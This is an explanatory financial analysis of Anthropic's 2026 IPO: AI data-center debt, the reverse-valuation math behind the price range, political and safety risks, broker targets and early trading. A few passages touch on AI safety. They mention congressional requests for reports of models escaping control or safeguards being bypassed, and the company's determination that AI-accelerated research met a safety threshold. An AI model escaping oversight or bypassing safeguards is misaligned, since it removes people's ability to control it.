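A company that builds a data center with its own money can survive overestimating its value. If the data center cost $100 and turns out to be worth $75, the company loses $25. If it had borrowed $80 of the $100, it would lose its entire $20 stake and the lender would lose $5. Lenders who fear such losses will charge higher interest or stop lending, which can halt construction even where demand is good. Debt also has to be repaid on fixed dates, so a borrower can go bankrupt because revenue arrives two years late.

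The largest companies issued $194 billion of highly rated bonds in the first half of 2026 and were on course to fund about a third of the year's capital spending that way, according to *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*, a summary by the stock-analysis service SentiSense. SentiSense also reports that Nvidia signed preliminary agreements in August with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for data centers and chips.

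Balance sheets show only part of what the companies owe. Morgan Stanley counted about $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies, and roughly $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear there, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Companies usually don't record a lease on an unfinished data center as debt until the lease begins. Adding this $3 trillion to Bloomberg's figure would probably count many of the same commitments twice.

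Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year and could absorb a bad investment. Companies with smaller profits or none are in more immediate danger, such as CoreWeave, whose debt had become very expensive to insure by November 5. Oracle was the first of the big companies to report negative free cash flow because of AI, and expects it to turn positive again in 2028. According to IT之家, Oracle plans to get there partly with financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers, which moves the early cost to other companies without reducing it.

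Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing for AI could raise other businesses' borrowing costs, and that a downturn among the technology giants could spread to the whole economy.

### The case for the spending

Optimists argue that it is unfair to compare this year's AI spending with this year's revenue, because revenue is growing fast and the data centers now under construction will serve customers in 2027 and later. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, an increase of 48%. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's cloud computing business grew 63% and Amazon's grew 28%, according to The Next Web.

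Demand for computing also seems to exceed supply. Anthropic has been buying expensive short-term capacity, which it would have little reason to do if capacity were sitting idle elsewhere. A shortage in 2026 is evidence against the claim that the industry has already built too much, though it may not last until 2028, when much of the capacity now on order will have opened.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the AI build-out with the early years of Amazon Web Services (AWS), when the company invested for years before demand caught up. AWS now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* objects that the AWS build-out cost a fraction as much. AWS shows that early losses can be worthwhile, but Amazon could have survived its failure far more easily than it could survive a failure of the AI build-out.

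Some optimists also think that a company that stops investing will fall behind. Thill, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, described the industry as "a game of leapfrog". In the same article, another analyst, Luria, said that shareholders understood the wish to invest but that the companies were "investing all our money". Both analysts can be right, because spending that each company needs to keep up can still leave all of them with a poor return.

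Finally, optimists argue that the same ability takes less computing every year. Suppose a developer spends $10 on computing to answer a legal question and charges $15. If better software lets the same chips answer twice as many questions, the cost per answer falls to $5. The developer can then charge $10, keep its $5 margin, and sell to people for whom $15 was too much. AI becomes worthwhile for more tasks without new data centers.

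For the data center's owner, however, the result depends on how many more questions people ask. If the number more than doubles, the chips stay busy and the owner can charge more for them. If it rises by only half, a quarter of the chips sit idle. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in the third quarter and its revenue still rose by nearly 50%, which suggests that cheaper AI attracts much more use. But OpenAI had also released new models, so the price cuts don't explain all of the growth, and growth stopped soon afterward.

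### The evidence that would settle it

Investors can't tell from negative free cash flow whether AI spending will pay off, because a company making an excellent investment would report it too. The order backlog is little better as evidence, since half of it depends on two developers that must first earn or raise the money. Rents for older chips would be more useful. If customers still rent four-year-old chips at a decent price, the lower rows of the payback table apply and the required revenue falls by billions.

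AI revenue is likely to last if the share of companies that see an effect on profit rises well above 37% while their spending on AI keeps growing. If customers keep saying that AI makes them productive but stop increasing their budgets, as OpenAI's customers reportedly did in the fall, it will be hard to find enough demand to fill the data centers.

The evidence so far supports doubts about how soon the spending will pay off much better than it supports the claim that it never can. On the assumptions above, the developers need about $464 billion of yearly revenue to justify the 2026 spending, and they have $131 billion. If revenue kept growing at 48% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, they would reach $464 billion in about ten months. At 20% a quarter it would take 21 months, and at 10% more than three years, by which time the chips bought in 2026 would be more than halfway through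 their assumed life.

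## Did political and safety risks lower the price?

Doubts about AI spending affect the whole industry, but by November 10 investors also knew about risks particular to Anthropic. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in the company's prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length alone is weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually risky. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks.

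Political opposition to data centers probably lowered the price, mainly by pushing down AI stocks in general. There is hardly any evidence that fear of the technology itself did.

### Criticism from both parties

Anthropic was in open conflict with the Trump administration well before anyone mentioned a $2 trillion valuation. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. The Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two clashed over military use of Claude. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, said there was definitely regulatory risk.

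*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic said it was still fighting in court against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and warned that export controls could return. Anthropic also disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". That might mean stricter enforcement than similar rivals face, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic expected to keep speaking out anyway, so investors couldn't count on it to ease tensions with the government by staying quiet.

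Republicans in Congress complained that Anthropic was too gloomy, while Democrats worried that it was not careful enough. On October 5, Republican Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, 2026).

On October 27, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei about the risks in the prospectus. She asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched what its models could do, and how going public would affect the danger, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*. She also asked him to explain the spending commitments that Anthropic could not cancel, and to say how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic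 IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) quotes her fear that Anthropic could leave "Americans holding the bag". On the same day, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies to report any incidents in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards.

Warren set a deadline of November 3, election day. 杨 found no public sign that Warren's letter changed the IPO's timetable. But the Democratic victory gave the letter more weight, because from January her party would control the Senate's committees and could demand answers by subpoena.

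Data centers were the political issue that most directly affected Anthropic's business. In a Gallup poll published in May, 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and about a quarter were in favor. By August, investors had repeatedly asked Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, how a slowdown in construction would affect the company, according to CNBC reporting relayed by 杨 in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. At the time, investors still expected a valuation of around $2 trillion.

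A week before the election, an Oxford economist called local opposition in states such as Ohio, Texas and Georgia the biggest threat to Anthropic's ambitions, according to *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026). *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026) reports that the governors-elect of all three states have called for moratoriums on new data centers.

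A moratorium might not hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. If construction slowed, computing power would become scarcer, and Anthropic, which has already contracted for about $900 billion of it, would be better placed than a company still looking. But some of Anthropic's contracts are for sites that have not opened yet. If those sites never open, Anthropic won't have the capacity to reach its revenue forecast.

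### How do investors price a catastrophe?

In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading AI developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* responded with a mock list of risk factors for the prospectus, beginning with the collapse of civilization.

The real document was tamer, although it did use the phrase "existential risks to humanity", which Direct Message News put in its headline (*Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making AI systems behave as intended mostly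 as an ordinary engineering problem.

An investor might worry more about Anthropic's caution than about human extinction, because a company that held back its best models would lose sales to competitors that didn't. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) points out that Amodei had argued in an essay weeks before the filing for slowing the development of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, however, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

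Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion if nothing terrible happens, but sees a 5% chance that the shares become worthless. The investor should value the company 5% lower, at $1.425 trillion. Such a risk would explain the whole drop from $2 trillion to the $1.33 trillion midpoint of the price range only if investors had newly come to see a one-in-three chance of losing everything.

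The risk of extinction is also an odd reason to ask for a discount, since extinction would make every other investment worthless too. A smaller disaster could hurt Anthropic's shareholders far more than the rest of the market, for example if criminals used Claude in a deadly attack and the government then banned its sale. A careful buyer would want a lower price to cover that risk.

### The November 10 amendment on faster AI research

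Anthropic uses its own models to help develop their successors, a process often called recursive self-improvement. It warned in the prospectus that this could be a "considerable safety risk", particularly if progress sped up sharply. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, includes a threshold for such an acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they normally would in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can meet the second test by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

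Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. A new model might take three months of programming and then three months of training on chips. If AI makes the programmers twice as fast, the work takes four and a half months instead of six, so the pace rises by only a third.

Anthropic changed its account of the threshold twice in about two weeks. On October 26, it warned only that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted in an amendment that this had already happened once and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the day it published the price range, it wrote in the second amendment that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic explained that it had reached this conclusion from its forecasts for later models and the general speed of its research, not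 from the performance of the models it already had.

Some coverage missed the change. Nolan reported on November 10 that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold and that no current model had crossed it, which had been Anthropic's position on November 2. The claim about current models was still broadly correct. In a document dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That doesn't contradict the determination, which concerns where the company expects its research to go.

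Investors had little means of checking Anthropic's November determination. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from it that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. But the November determination depends on forecasts, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. The filing also doesn't give a date or size for the acceleration Anthropic expects.

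Meeting the threshold doesn't seem to require Anthropic to do anything that would cost it much revenue. The plans Zinner describes include recording critical development work, watching for dangerous behavior by staff or AI systems, and testing models more systematically. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

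### What prospective buyers objected to

If one of these risks caused the valuation to fall, investors should have learned about it before the fall. The next table compares the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Valuation under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| June | Export control and Pentagon dispute | Reached $2 trillion in August |
| August | Investors' questions about data center opposition | About $2 trillion |
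| September | Staff warnings about extinction | About $2 trillion |
| October 26–28 | Prospectus and Warren's letter | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 2 | "May imminently meet" the threshold | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 3 | Democratic victory in the midterms | $1.2–1.3 trillion by November 6 |
| November 10 | Determination that the threshold was met | Range of $1.26–1.41 trillion, published that day |

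The largest drop, from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, came before the public prospectus and Warren's letter. Some investors may have seen the risk factors in September, when a draft of the prospectus leaked, but the valuation stayed near $2 trillion until they learned that growth had slowed. The table can't rule out that the older risks held the price down all along. Without the Pentagon dispute, for example, the August backers might have hoped for more than $2 trillion.

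The election is the only political event in the table with a lower valuation right after it. On November 6, Reuters reported investors' doubts about the roadshow. The four people it cited gave mostly financial reasons for wanting a bigger discount, namely Anthropic's quarterly losses and its large commitments to partners, although the headline was about an "AI backlash". Two of them added that investors were waiting for October's revenue, which Anthropic had left blank in its filing. Reuters also mentioned geopolitical uncertainty and the fall in technology stocks.

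The backlash in the headline was mainly the success of ballot measures against data centers, which threatened the whole industry. Anthropic's price fell by about as much as AI stocks did, so any extra discount for its own disputes with politicians was probably small.

No investor seems to have said publicly that they would pay less because Anthropic's technology was dangerous. This is only weak evidence that safety risks did not lower the price, because most of the investors in these reports were anonymous, and a fund manager with moral or safety objections may not have bid. But buyers had no reason to hide an objection that could have got them a lower price, and they complained freely about growth, losses and commitments.

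The best-known safety criticism of the IPO came too late to affect the range. On November 18, eight days after Anthropic published the range, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". That evening, Anthropic set an offer price above the top of the range. Warren and other critics warned of a danger to the financial system in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) on November 19, the first day of trading.

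### Could faster research have raised the price?

The November 10 determination was arguably good news for shareholders. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, so meeting the threshold would mean the plan was working. If Anthropic then reached the revenue forecast for 2028 six months early, an investor who wants a return of 15% a year would pay about 7% more for the business. At the midpoint of the range, that is roughly $95 billion, more than half of the $170 billion the valuation lost after the election.

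That gain would shrink if OpenAI and Google also sped up, since customers could then get better models from all of them and prices would fall. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claimed in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals without this kind of acceleration. In that case, investors who had valued the company at $1.5 trillion were already assuming some acceleration, and the determination should have added less.

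Anthropic's order book filled quickly after November 10. This fits the optimistic reading, but a much simpler explanation is that the same amendment included October's revenue run rate of $81 billion, which investors had been waiting for. Many buyers may not have noticed the new sentence about the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

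## Why was the range still above the private valuation, and what growth did it assume?

Despite worries about growth, costs and politics, even the bottom of the range valued Anthropic at almost $300 billion more than private investors had in May. Revenue had risen so much since then that the valuation could go up even though investors were paying less per dollar of revenue.

### The funding round of May 2026

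On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Chatly's *Anthropic Raises $65 Billion in Series H Funding at $965 Billion Valuation* lists six co-leads, including Capital Group, Coatue and Singapore's state fund GIC, and other large investors such as Blackstone and Fidelity. Cloud providers had already promised $15 billion of the total, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*. The other $50 billion was new commitments.

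The $900 billion sometimes quoted for the same round is the pre-money valuation, which is Anthropic's value before the new investment. Adding the $65 billion in cash that Anthropic received gives the post-money valuation of $965 billion. The May investors together received about 6.7% of the company for their $65 billion.

The valuations reported for the November range are also post-money, since they count the shares Anthropic was about to sell. On the fully diluted share count, $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion is 31% to 46% above $965 billion. But part of that increase is the new buyers' cash, about $85 billion at the midpoint including the private placement. Without that cash, the range was equivalent to a valuation of roughly $1.18 trillion to $1.32 trillion, so a May investor's shares had gained 22% to 37%, or slightly less if Anthropic had also promised its staff new stock since May.

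The range was no higher than the valuation implied by recent trades between private investors. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) cites a late-October valuation of $1.4 trillion from Nasdaq Private Market, a platform for trading shares in unlisted companies.

### A higher price at a lower multiple

The next table divides each valuation by the latest run-rate revenue. The February valuation comes from AlgeriaTech, and the February run rate comes from *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook research note published in June.

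| Valuation | Amount | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November range, bottom | $1.26 trillion | $81 billion | 16 |
| November range, top | $1.41 trillion | $81 billion | 17 |

A company can be worth more at a lower revenue multiple because investors who pay a high multiple are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. Suppose investors expect a startup to be worth $1,000 in five years and want a return of 15% a year. They will pay about $500 for it today, which is 25 times its revenue of $20. A year later, revenue has doubled to $40, as they expected, and they still expect the startup to reach $1,000 on schedule. It is now worth about $570 because the wait is a year shorter, but that is only 14 times revenue.

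Some of the fall in Anthropic's multiple was harmless in this way. But investors who wanted 15% a year would have expected a gain of only about 7% between May and November, and the range implied at least three times that. Anthropic had evidently done better than they had assumed. In June, Rolfes expected Anthropic's 2026 revenue to be $35 billion to $44 billion, and Anthropic expected a run rate of $50 billion by the end of that month. The run rate was $65 billion a month later, and by November, Goldman Sachs forecast revenue of about $52 billion for the year.

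The multiple also fell because growth had slowed in the third quarter and AI stocks had dropped. At May's multiple, October's run rate would have implied a valuation of $1.66 trillion, about $330 billion above the midpoint of the range. The multiples alone don't show how much of that gap came from this bad news and how much from the normal decline in a multiple as expected growth arrives.

### Why the multiples differ so much

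After Anthropic's shares began trading, Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the valuation at about 40 times sales over the previous 12 months. Most of the difference from the 16 or 17 times above comes from using a different revenue figure, as the next table shows for the top of the range.

| Revenue measure | Amount | Multiple at $1.41 trillion |
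|---|---|---|
| 12 months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 40 |
| Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026 | $52 billion | 27 |
| Run rate at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 17 |
| Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027 | $136 billion | 10 |
| Company forecast for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 7 |

The first amount is an estimate that adds roughly $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025 to revenue for the first nine months of 2026. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) reports the Goldman Sachs forecasts. The first four multiples would be within about 10% of each other at a company whose sales grow 5% a year, but Anthropic's revenue for the past 12 months includes a quarter when the business was about a tenth of its later size.

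Reuters' figure is also imprecise. Reuters gave a multiple of about 40 times sales on November 20, when it put the fully diluted valuation at $1.7 trillion, and again on November 24, when the valuation was about $1.5 trillion, as Dina (2026) relays in *Anthropic falls below its $83 IPO price*. With sales of $35 billion, the multiple was closer to 48 on the first date and 42 on the second.

Rolfes points out another problem, which affects every row of the table. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as its own revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps. This makes Anthropic's multiples look lower than those of a company that counts only what it receives.

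### How much revenue would justify the range?

A reverse valuation starts from the price and calculates what the company has to achieve for buyers to earn a fair return. This example uses round numbers for illustration. It assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year for five years, that Anthropic will keep 25% of its revenue as profit, and that it will issue no new shares. It also assumes that in 2031 the company will be valued at 25 times its yearly profit, which is about how Nasdaq 100 companies were valued in August relative to their next year's earnings.

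At the top of the range, Anthropic's valuation is $1.41 trillion. For investors to earn 10% a year, the company has to be worth about $2.27 trillion in 2031. At 25 times earnings, that requires a yearly profit of $91 billion, which at a 25% profit margin requires revenue of about $363 billion. The formula for the required revenue is V × (1 + r)^n ÷ (m × p), where V is today's valuation, r the required annual return, n the number of years, m the multiple of earnings and p the profit margin.

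Anthropic would therefore have to grow about 35% a year from October's run rate of $81 billion. A valuation of $2 trillion would require revenue of about $515 billion, or growth of 45% a year. Both results depend heavily on the margin.

| Profit margin | Revenue needed at $1.26 trillion | At $1.41 trillion | At $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $541 billion (46% a year) | $605 billion (50%) | $859 billion (60%) |
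| 20% | $406 billion (38%) | $454 billion (41%) | $644 billion (51%) |
| 25% | $325 billion (32%) | $363 billion (35%) | $515 billion (45%) |
| 30% | $271 billion (27%) | $303 billion (30%) | $429 billion (40%) |

An investor who pays $2 trillion and expects a 30% margin needs slightly less growth than one who pays $1.41 trillion and expects a 20% margin. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15% before stock-based pay and taxes, so even the table's top row assumes some improvement.

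The revenue needed for $1.41 trillion rises from $363 billion to about $454 billion if investors either want a return of 15% a year or will pay only 20 times earnings in 2031. The $363 billion figure also assumes no new shares, which is generous to Anthropic because it pays its staff partly in stock. If the number of shares grows 3% a year, the revenue needed is about $421 billion.

On the same assumptions, May's valuation of $965 billion required growth of 40% a year from the $47 billion run rate at the time. The November range assumed that Anthropic would eventually be larger but would grow more slowly, because some of the growth had already happened.

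Anthropic's revenue grew more than 35% in the third quarter alone, but hardly any company has grown 35% a year for five years from so large a base. Meeting its own forecast for 2028 would take Anthropic more than halfway to the 2031 revenue needed to justify the top of the range. It would then need to grow about 23% a year until 2031 to reach that revenue, or about 38% a year to justify $2 trillion. Buyers who believed the forecast could therefore still disagree about the price, depending on how soon they expected growth to slow afterward.

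Rolfes did a stricter calculation in June. He assumed that investors wanted a 12% annual return and that Anthropic's cash flow would grow only 3% a year after 2030. On those assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Scaling his result up to $1.41 trillion gives a required revenue of roughly $500 billion to $660 billion, a year sooner than in the example above.

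Most of the difference comes from the value assumed for the company at the end of the forecast. To an investor who wants a 12% annual return, a cash flow that grows 3% a year forever is worth about 11 times its next yearly amount, while the example assumes a sale at 25 times profit. Eleven seems too low for a company that would still have been growing very fast the year before. But 25 is reasonable only if buyers in 2031 still expect good growth, and if they don't, the range looks expensive.

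Ken Mahoney, who runs an asset management firm and advised against buying the shares, told Chittum about another estimate, from a Financial Times column. It said Anthropic needs more than $600 billion a year in revenue to earn an adequate return on its infrastructure commitments. That is close to the $605 billion in the table for a valuation of $1.41 trillion and a 15% margin. The column addressed a different question, but a company that spends a large share of its revenue on computing will have a low margin and therefore need enormous sales.

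### Independent valuations

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, distinguishes between pricing a company, which means applying a multiple that others are paying, and valuing it from the cash it will produce. He expected investors to price Anthropic, but he tried to value it in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), published on October 28.

He arrived at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界. He assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion in 2036, that Anthropic would keep 27.5% of it as operating profit, and that investors required a return of 9.74%. He also assumed that each extra $3 of yearly revenue would take $1 of investment. His forecast requires revenue to grow 34% a year for ten years from about $52 billion in 2026, which is almost the same pace as in the example above but for twice as long.

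Damodaran's valuation, published before the November sell-off, was only 5% above the top of the range. That is some evidence that the range was reasonable on Anthropic's prospects alone, but not strong evidence, because his forecasts for 2036 revenue ran from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. He also considered the prospectus a poor guide to the company's long-term future.

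Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan gave a higher valuation of $1.7 trillion, or $92 a share, in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026), published the day before the price range. He expected revenue to grow 47% a year for five years, to about $357 billion in 2031. That is almost exactly what the example requires for a valuation of $1.41 trillion, so Khan must expect higher profits or longer growth to reach $1.7 trillion.

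Khan thought much of the growth would come from existing customers. Almost 12,000 of them spent more than $100,000 a year, but the Fortune 500 companies in that group spent less than 0.1% of their total expenditures on Claude. If all of Anthropic's customers spent four and a half times as much, its revenue would reach $363 billion without any new customers, and those Fortune 500 companies would still be spending less than 0.5% of their expenditures on Claude. The goal looks harder to reach when compared with technology budgets, because Khan's figures for Anthropic's share of world spending on software and IT services imply that $363 billion would be about 8% of that spending in 2031.

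Khan also expected Anthropic to keep a good part of what its customers pay. In *Chasing New Frontiers* (2026), he argued that large companies will pay extra for the best models, and that Anthropic's research knowledge and long computing contracts give it an advantage over competitors. This argument fails if cheap models become good enough for most work.

Khan's pessimistic case assumes slower adoption and such competition from models that anyone can download and run. In that case, he values Anthropic at $25 a share, about a third of the midpoint of the price range. His optimistic case gives $188 a share, or $3.4 trillion. On November 11, he added that even this could be too low if AI began to speed up its own development, although he thought this would widen the range of outcomes in both directions.

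Khan's multiples imply 2027 revenue of about $131 billion in both the middle and optimistic cases, close to Goldman Sachs' $136 billion. The optimistic valuation is twice the middle one because the two cases differ about what happens after 2027. In the pessimistic case, 2027 revenue is around $80 billion, which would mean no growth from October's run rate.

Khan blamed the low range on investors' mood rather than on Anthropic's business. That explanation fits the November part of the fall from $2 trillion, but it fits the larger October part less well because investors had just learned that growth was slowing.

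PitchBook, which Morningstar owns, was more skeptical than its parent. In June, Rolfes' middle case valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion, and only his optimistic case, at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, included the later IPO range. That case required gross margins of at least 55%, but the third-quarter margin was about 42% by his method, which subtracts all computing costs from revenue. However, he had underestimated the year's revenue, so his June figures were probably too low by November. On November 20, with the shares at about $91, he told Reuters that "the growth plan is largely priced in".

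Ludovic Phalippou, also a finance professor, argued in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026) that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, and that the inputs to valuation models matter far more than the mathematics. The spread between Khan's cases supports his argument. His own valuation of under $1 billion is best taken as a provocation, since Anthropic held more than 130 times that in cash and short-term investments. A reverse valuation partly avoids his objection because it only calculates what buyers have to believe and leaves them to judge whether they believe it.

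### The brokers' price targets

Brokerage analysts publish price targets, usually the share price they expect in about a year. The next table converts their targets for Anthropic into company valuations, based on 18 billion shares. The last column uses the reverse valuation's assumptions, but with four years left instead of five. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) gives the average target for the five buy ratings published by November 19. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) gives the targets from Wedbush, Canaccord and Oppenheimer.

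| Broker | Target | Valuation | Revenue needed in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five buy ratings | about $116 | $2.1 trillion | $489 billion |
| Wedbush | $120 | $2.2 trillion | $506 billion |
| Canaccord | $135 | $2.4 trillion | $569 billion |
| Needham, Oppenheimer | $150 | $2.7 trillion | $632 billion |

Needham's analyst, Scott Berg, bases his target on how quickly businesses are adopting programming tools such as Claude Code, and expects revenue to grow 156% in 2027. He told Chittum that "the history of the world’s never seen growth like this before at this scale". Such growth is a good reason to pay a high price, but there is no earlier case from which to judge how long it will last, and Needham's target requires growth of about 51% a year until 2031.

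Canaccord argues that Anthropic can sell to more than technology departments, because companies may pay for Claude with money they now spend on labor and operations. If that is right, 8% of the software and IT market is the wrong measure, and revenue of $569 billion is less implausible. Wedbush makes a similar argument about knowledge work and adds that businesses have only begun to adopt AI. On December 1, MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that Baird had also started coverage with a buy rating and a target 13% above the current price. Baird's analyst thought investors were too pessimistic about AI.

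A bank that earns fees from an IPO has a reason to praise the company. Goldman Sachs, whose forecasts for 2026 and 2027 appear above, was one of the two banks leading the sale. Needham had no part in it, according to Dina. Wedbush, Canaccord and Oppenheimer probably had none either, since American rules bar participating firms from publishing research in the first ten days after an IPO, and all three published within six days. Baird began publishing after the ten days had passed, so its timing doesn't show whether it took part.

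Brokers that aren't selling the shares may still hope for later business from Anthropic, and brokers tend to publish far more buy ratings than sell ratings anyway. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global, started coverage without a rating or price target.

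## What did the sale and the first weeks of trading show about the range?

Investors were trading Anthropic's shares on an exchange nine days after the company published its price range, so the range is easier to judge than forecasts for 2031, which will take years to check.

On November 18, Anthropic set the offer price at $83, 6% above the top of the range and 12% above its midpoint. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, fully diluted. The first trade the next morning, at $111.50, valued it at just over $2 trillion. The shares closed below the offer price on the fourth day of trading, but by December 4 they had climbed to about $126, or nearly $2.3 trillion. The price moved so much in those two and a half weeks that almost every opinion about the range looked right at some point.

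### How 825 million shares became 980 million

Reports on demand for the shares gave few figures. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes it as strong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but his own company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

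The final terms are better evidence. Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares on sale, according to Reuters' *Anthropic hits $2 trillion market value in IPO debut; major indexes fall* (2026). The sale brought in $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which works out to about 979.5 million shares, 19% more than the 825 million on offer on November 10. Buyers put in a third more than the $61 billion the original offering would have raised at the midpoint of the range, while the market was falling.

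The underwriters' option came on top of the enlarged sale. A 15% option on the original 825 million shares would have brought the total to only 949 million. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) reports that the IPO and the private placement together raised $119.5 billion. Subtracting the $26 billion placement leaves $93.5 billion, which is 15% more than the enlarged sale's $81.3 billion.

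Almost all the additional shares must have come from Anthropic itself. The seven founders sold nearly $2 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). Existing holders were offering 23,648,646 shares on November 10, worth $1.96 billion at $83, so that part of the sale apparently didn't grow. That number divides exactly by seven, so each founder seems to have sold 3,378,378 shares, worth $250 million at the midpoint of the range and $280 million at the offer price.

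With the option and the placement in some totals and not in others, it's easy to compare Anthropic's sale with SpaceX's wrongly.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| With the underwriters' full option | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |

Anthropic's sale was about 8% larger than SpaceX's, with or without the banks' option to buy extra shares. Comparing Anthropic's $81.3 billion, which excludes the option, with SpaceX's $86.2 billion, which includes it, would wrongly leave SpaceX with the record. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) calls Anthropic's listing the largest on record at $107.3 billion, but that figure overstates the sale because it includes the private placement. Anthropic's total with the option, $93.5 billion, is a maximum, because for part of the option's 30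 days the banks could buy shares on the market for less than $83 instead of exercising it.

### The first eleven days of trading

The valuations in the next table are fully diluted and assume 18 billion shares, as for the range.

| 2026 | Share price | Valuation | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | +34% |
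| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | +17% |
| November 20, close | about $89 | $1.60 trillion | +7% |
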